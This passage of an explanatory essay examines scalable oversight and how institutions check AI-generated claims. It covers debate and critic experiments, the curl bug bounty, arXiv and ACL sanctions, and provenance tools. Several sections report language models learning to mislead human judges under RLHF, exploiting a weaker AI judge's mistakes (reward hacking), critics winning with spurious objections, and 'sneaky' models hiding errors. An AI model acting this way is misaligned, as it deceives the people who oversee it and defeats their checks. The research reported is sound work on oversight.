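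| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are too small to distinguish from chance. In both of those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's opinion, and tended to repeat it. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge, and the judge tested the critic's claims. A good critic can make its claims easy to test, for example by supplying an input on which the program fails.

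Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they have only five pairs. Still, it suggests that anyone buying an AI critic would do well to try both the critic and the judge on cases with known answers before relying on them together.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first comments. Removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so leaving them out saves money. An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Arnesen and colleagues found in 2024 that the strongest alternative to debate was to give the judge a separate argument for each answer.

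Some researchers think the debaters should cooperate instead. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level questions on which two LLMs had given different answers, at least one of them right. They told the models to look for the exact point they disagreed on and to switch sides if the other had the better case. Weaker LLM judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

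This looks like a good way to get a better answer from honest models but a weaker check on dishonest ones. When the two models agree, the judge almost always accepts their answer, so accuracy depends mainly on the models. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow instructions and reason reliably, but a model whose owner wants it to promote a falsehood would have no reason to switch sides.

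### Critics that find bugs and invent them

OpenAI tested a one-sided version of debate on real computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to point out errors in programs written by ChatGPT. To get difficult examples with known answers, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and check that an AI critic sometimes missed each one.

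CriticGPT caught substantially more of the hidden bugs than contractors who reviewed the code without its help. The contractors typically spent about 50 minutes on each example. On errors ChatGPT had made by itself, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues note that the contractors were experienced programmers but often didn't know the software library involved, and that better reviewers surely exist.

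CriticGPT also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft deleted some of its comments and occasionally added their own. Their critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT's alone and included fewer false ones.

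The researchers then ran CriticGPT on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a person had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second person judged the answer substantially worse than its rating in 24% of cases, so most of its objections were false or minor. But without a critique, a second person gave such a low rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers, which means CriticGPT helped people find errors they would have missed.

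### Training for approval

Developers train LLMs partly by rewarding answers that people approve of, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people can't tell when an answer is wrong, this can reward convincing mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, using automatic scores designed to imitate human approval. People then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

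After the training, the models were barely more accurate, but people approved their answers more often. In one version of the reading test, judges accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before the training and 65.1% after it. The trained models cited selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. The judges had only three minutes, and reading the passage would take about fifteen, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument.

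These figures now look doubtful. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports major bugs in the training code that made the set-up unrealistic and especially easy for a model to exploit. Chandna and colleagues corrected and reran one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original conclusion. They still accept the general point that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people.

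A newer experiment shows the effect with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The model's answers improved at first, but then it learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

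Adding a critic largely prevented this. The critic was the same model in a different role. It tried to convince the judge that the answer was wrong, and gained whatever reward the first model lost. The judge remained reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because a developer without the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

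The critic could cheat too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time, because the judge favored long ones. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit also keeps the critic from fully explaining complicated errors, but the researchers think debate training without some such restriction would probably produce a critic that fools the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections even as the answers improved.

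The same competition that trains a critic to find errors can also train it to make false accusations. An organisation training its own AI fact-checker would face this risk if it rewarded the checker for each refutation that a human editor accepted. If editors were too busy to check everything, the checker would learn which false refutations they were likely to believe.

Training can also make a model's answers easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of model together. A small "verifier" predicted whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" model earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model earned rewards for wrong solutions that fooled it. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time checked the helpful model's solutions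 more accurately.

However, people became less accurate when they checked the sneaky model's solutions. The method therefore makes a claim easier to verify if whoever makes it wants people to be able to check it. A fabricator could use the same method to produce errors that readers are less likely to notice.

### Shared blind spots

Catalini, Hui and Wu warned that AI systems that check each other may share blind spots. Few studies have directly measured how often different models make the same mistakes, but there is clearer evidence about whose mistakes are hardest to catch. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 LLMs solve more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions.

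Stronger models made errors that were harder to detect. As the models writing the solutions improved, judges rejected a much smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. This is probably because strong models avoid obvious mistakes, so the ones that remain look plausible. A stronger model can still do less harm overall because it makes fewer errors.

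For the same reason, a weaker model can be good value if another model checks its work. When Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter out answers it judged wrong, the performance gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the three times larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. But a stronger judge brought little benefit when the problems were very hard or very easy, or when the model answering them was already strong.

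These were honest mistakes, so the results may not apply directly to fabricated claims.

If checkers do share blind spots, adding more of them soon stops helping. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that n judges are worth:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between their mistakes. The panel of nine AI judges that was worth about two independent votes implies a correlation of about 0.44. With that correlation, even 100 judges would be worth only 2.3.

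Carro and colleagues' results with AI panels fit this pattern. Going from three judges to seven brought no significant improvement. Using different models as judges mattered more. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, their accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance. When the seven judges were a mix of five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

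The copies tended to follow the majority, even when it was wrong. In panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in the mixed panels, where judges in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. This is good evidence for using different models, but the comparison isn't perfect, because the researchers told each judge what to believe at the start and gave the judges in the mixed panels different personalities.

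A study by Lu and colleagues, which Zhou and colleagues cite, also found that checking works particularly well when the checker comes from a different model family. So a newsroom that writes with one company's model would do better to check with another company's. The second model would still miss any mistakes that both models picked up in training.

### As the gap in ability grows

Khan and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, and Kenton and colleagues found the same but smaller effect in 2024. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger authors are harder to check. These results are compatible because a stronger debater has an equally strong opponent, but the judge checking a stronger author hasn't improved.

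Engels and colleagues (2025) studied directly how the gap between an overseer and the system it oversees affects the result. According to Elasky and colleagues, they used four games, including debates and a search for malicious code that one player has hidden in a program. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one player's rating is D points higher, the other's expected chance of winning is

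1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. At a given gap in ratings, debate gave the overseer the best chance of success of the four games. But in every game, oversight succeeded less often as the other system became stronger.

One response is to close a large gap in small steps, using each trusted system to help oversee a slightly stronger one. Errors then accumulate along the chain. If each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of success, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. Using five larger steps would help only if each succeeded more than 90% of the time, and each overseer would have to check a system further above its own level.

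## Can rules make the claimant pay for the checking?

If checking a claim continues to take more work than making one, an institution can change who bears the burden. It can refuse claims submitted without evidence, or punish people for claims that turn out to be false. Either rule makes careless claims harder or riskier to make.

A simple sum gives the size of the penalty needed. Let g be what someone gains from a careless claim, including the time saved by not checking it. Let q be the chance of getting caught and L the cost of the penalty. The claim pays only if

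g > q × L

Suppose a lawyer saves $1,500 worth of work by not checking an LLM's brief, and the fine for invented cases is $5,000. Skipping the check pays unless the chance of getting caught is at least 30%. An institution that audits only one claim in 50 can still deter false claims if it always recognises them and the penalty is more than 50 times the gain. But the penalty deters only people who know the odds of being audited and have something to lose.

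### The curl bug bounty

curl is free software for transferring data, with perhaps 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project paid people who reported security flaws, from $500 for a minor one to $10,000 for a critical one. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, counts 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Over 15% of reports used to describe a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. If a report takes three hours to assess, the work needed to find one real vulnerability rose from less than 20 hours to more than 60.

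Many of the bad reports were AI-written. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes one from May 2025 that included output from a debugging session as proof. The session was fake, and the function supposedly at fault did not exist in curl.

A $500 reward makes a report worth $25 on average even if its chance of success is only 5%, and an LLM can write one for almost nothing. Stenberg first tried to deter such reports with rules and penalties. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl removed the financial incentive by ending the bounty.

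By late February reports had "dried out substantially", but they soon came back. In April, Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the volume at about twice the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. Asked what the project had done to improve the reports, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Ending the bounty may have discouraged some careless reporters, but it can't explain the improvement. The bounty may not fully explain the flood either, because other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no similar rise.

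According to Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026), invented reports were "practically gone" by October, although every recent report had involved AI. Many reports now include a good reproducer, a program or set of steps that triggers the bug. Maintainers can run the reproducer to check the report, so it works like a certificate.

AI has also found many real flaws in curl. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) credits one security company's AI tools with 35 published vulnerabilities. In November, Anthropic's scanning service submitted another 45 reports. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it warned about. So 41 of the 45 reports pointed to a real problem, but people still had to work out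 which ones were dangerous.

Penalties for false claims don't help when claims are numerous and mostly accurate. Each report takes hours to days to process, and better reports take longer, according to Stenberg's slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). About ten arrived every day during one week in October, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. At three hours each, that would keep nearly four people busy full time. Since 26 October, curl has handled less serious reports in public so that outsiders can help. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg accepts that this won't reduce the work per report but hopes more people will share it.

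A reader of Brockmeier's article suggested charging $10 per report and paying $20 if the bug is real. Reporters would then make money on average only if they were right more than half the time. A careless reporter who is right 5% of the time would lose an average of $9 per report, and an honest one who is right 15% of the time would still lose $7. Stenberg has rejected entry fees for now, because international payments and refunds would create more work and some people with real findings would stay away.

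### Bans, caps and rejected papers

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit LLM output they evidently haven't checked. CERN Courier (2026) lists invented references and leftover comments from the model as examples of sufficient evidence. After the year, some authors must submit work that has passed peer review, typically three papers, before arXiv lifts all restrictions. Co-authors share responsibility if they agreed to be listed.

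The penalty looks large enough to deter authors from skipping the check. Suppose an author saves 45 minutes by not checking the references, one unchecked list in six contains an invented work, and arXiv catches one in five of those lists. The chance of getting caught is then one in 30, so the ban deters the author only if it would set them back more than 22.5 hours of work. A year's ban would surely do that to a researcher in a field that relies on arXiv.

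Detection is the weaker part. Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that detection tools take a lot of work to test and deploy, and soon go out of date.

Submissions have kept rising since the ban. arXiv received about 30,000 papers a month from March to July, and 40,363 in September. Boboris (2026) adds in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that September's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets. The rate of invented citations would be a better test of the ban than the number of submissions, since authors can check their references and still submit more papers.

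On 1 October arXiv also limited authors to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once (Gault, 2026). Under this limit, a careless paper takes a place the author could have given to a better one. But arXiv received a record 42,152 papers in October, 4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month of data is too little to judge the rule, and the cap doesn't restrict authors who submit only one or two papers. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, as Victor Galitski of the University of Maryland points out in a report by the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026).

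ACL 2026, a leading conference on language processing, punished invented references more severely. It rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted, after software flagged suspicious references and senior organisers confirmed that the cited works did not exist. The papers had to go through the normal resubmission process.

ACL also requires submitting authors to review papers, and in May 2026 it responded to a surge in submissions by increasing the amount of reviewing they must do, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy*. This gives the work of checking directly to the people making claims, and it brings in more reviewers as submissions grow. However, reluctant reviewers may do the work badly.

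### Courts and Wikipedia

Courts have an advantage over journals because each side has a strong reason to look for mistakes in the other's filings. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, the airline's lawyers could not find several decisions their opponents had cited. ChatGPT had invented them, and the judge fined the lawyers responsible and their firm $5,000.

Some penalties have since become harsher. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over invented citations, because she thought fines were not deterring people. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were fabricated. The court refused to make him pay the other side's costs, partly because the other side had not noticed the fabrications.

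The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It had more than 700 by December 2025, most of them from that year, and the total will be well above that now. More people are using LLMs and courts have learned what to look for, so the growth doesn't prove that sanctions have failed. Many of the cases also involve people representing themselves, who have no law licence to lose and may never have heard of the problem.

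English Wikipedia instead makes bad pages less work to deal with. Since August 2025, administrators have been able to delete an AI-written page immediately if it shows clear signs that nobody reviewed it, such as references to works that don't exist or a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user. Otherwise, deletion often requires a discussion of about a week. An administrator who finds one of these signs doesn't need to check the page's other claims. The rule doesn't catch people who remove the signs before posting, though finding every invented reference may take them some work.

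### Signed photographs and watermarks

Rules that demand evidence are easier to apply if files carry a record of their origin. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records. A camera or program that follows the standard calculates a hash, a short code that depends on the whole image, and records it with details such as the device, the time and any edits. It then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature, and if someone has changed the image, the hash won't match.

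SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, changes an AI-generated image in small ways that people can't see but Google's detector can. The changes are in the picture itself, so they usually survive cropping and compression.

| | Signed record (C2PA) | Watermark (SynthID) |
|---|---|---|
| What its presence shows | A particular key signed the file, and the image hasn't changed since | An AI tool that uses SynthID probably made or edited the image |
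| What its presence doesn't show | That the scene was real | That the image is misleading, or who made it |
| What its absence shows | Very little, because most cameras don't sign photos and many websites remove the record | Very little, because many AI tools don't use SynthID and heavy editing can destroy it |

Even a valid signature can be misleading. Someone can photograph a fake picture on a screen, and the camera will sign the result. In 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer got a camera to sign an image it had not taken.

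Both methods are widely used, but neither is close to universal. Leica sold the first camera with C2PA signing in 2023, Google's Pixel 10 phones have signed their photos since 2025, and OpenAI and Adobe attach records to AI-generated images. Google said in November 2025 that it had put SynthID watermarks on more than 20 billion items.

A missing signature will be stronger evidence that a photo is fake as more cameras sign their photos. Suppose half of 100 news photos are real and the fakes have no valid camera signature. If cameras signed 10% of the real ones, 45 of the 95 unsigned photos would be real, so a missing signature would barely change the odds. If cameras signed 95% of the real ones, only about 5% of the unsigned photos would be real. An editor could then reasonably ask for a signed original, though requests like this would be hard on people with old cameras.

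Signatures are most useful to honest people who want to prove something. A signed record from the camera would have been good evidence that the photograph from Mitch McConnell's office was genuine. Watermarks could not have helped, because they identify only AI-generated images. Someone faking an image can also avoid a watermark by using an open model that doesn't add one.

### The cost to honest people

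An institution can penalize innocent authors, especially if it relies on software. When Sakai and colleagues looked for invented references in language-processing papers, their software flagged 2,950 papers, but hand checks confirmed only 295. A conference that punished every flagged paper would have punished nine innocent teams for each guilty one. ACL avoided this by having people confirm each case. ICLR (2026) had at least three people review each flagged paper and let authors appeal.

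Sakai and colleagues also argue that a confirmed invented reference should not lead to an immediate penalty, because authors may have copied it from Google Scholar or a reference manager. They would rather give authors tools to check papers before submission. ACL, however, holds authors responsible for every reference, wherever it came from. That seems fair in principle, but for one copied mistake, a correction and a warning would be more proportionate than a year's ban.

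Punishing people for AI-written text is riskier, because nobody can look up who wrote a sentence. After using a commercial AI-text detector, NeurIPS decided to reject 178 of the roughly 970 submissions (18.4%) to its 2026 track for position papers. Another 123 risked rejection unless their authors could provide evidence of substantial human work. The organisers ran several analyses to rule out large numbers of false positives. But if people wrote 800 of the papers and the detector wrongly flagged 1% of those, eight human-written papers would still be rejected.

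Anonymous fabricators can ignore most penalties, because for someone who can open a new account, L in the deterrence sum is only the time and money that takes. Institutions can respond by requiring a real identity. ACL Rolling Review, for example, requires authors to have a profile with their affiliation history and email addresses. This works for conferences but not for most of the internet, and it would silence some people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Demanding evidence is often better, because a reproducer or a formal proof works just as well when nobody knows who sent it.

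Entry requirements are also hardest on newcomers. An academic email address used to be enough to submit to arXiv, but since January new authors have also needed an endorsement from an established one. An independent researcher with no contacts may find this difficult. But newcomers also suffer if arXiv does nothing, because low-quality papers can delay good ones by days or weeks. Its nearly 300 volunteer moderators handle about 1,000 papers a day, and in October almost 4,000 were waiting. Sigurðsson admits that the cap has delayed some good papers too.

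All these rules give more power to whoever decides what counts as evidence. Authors whom arXiv turns away can post elsewhere, which limits arXiv's power but also moves the problem to other sites. A lawyer can't choose a different court so easily, and photographers depend on the organisations that decide which C2PA certificates to trust. Appeals help limit this power, and so does making decisions in public, as curl now does with its less serious reports. Anyone can read those reports and challenge the maintainers' verdict, though few people have the time.
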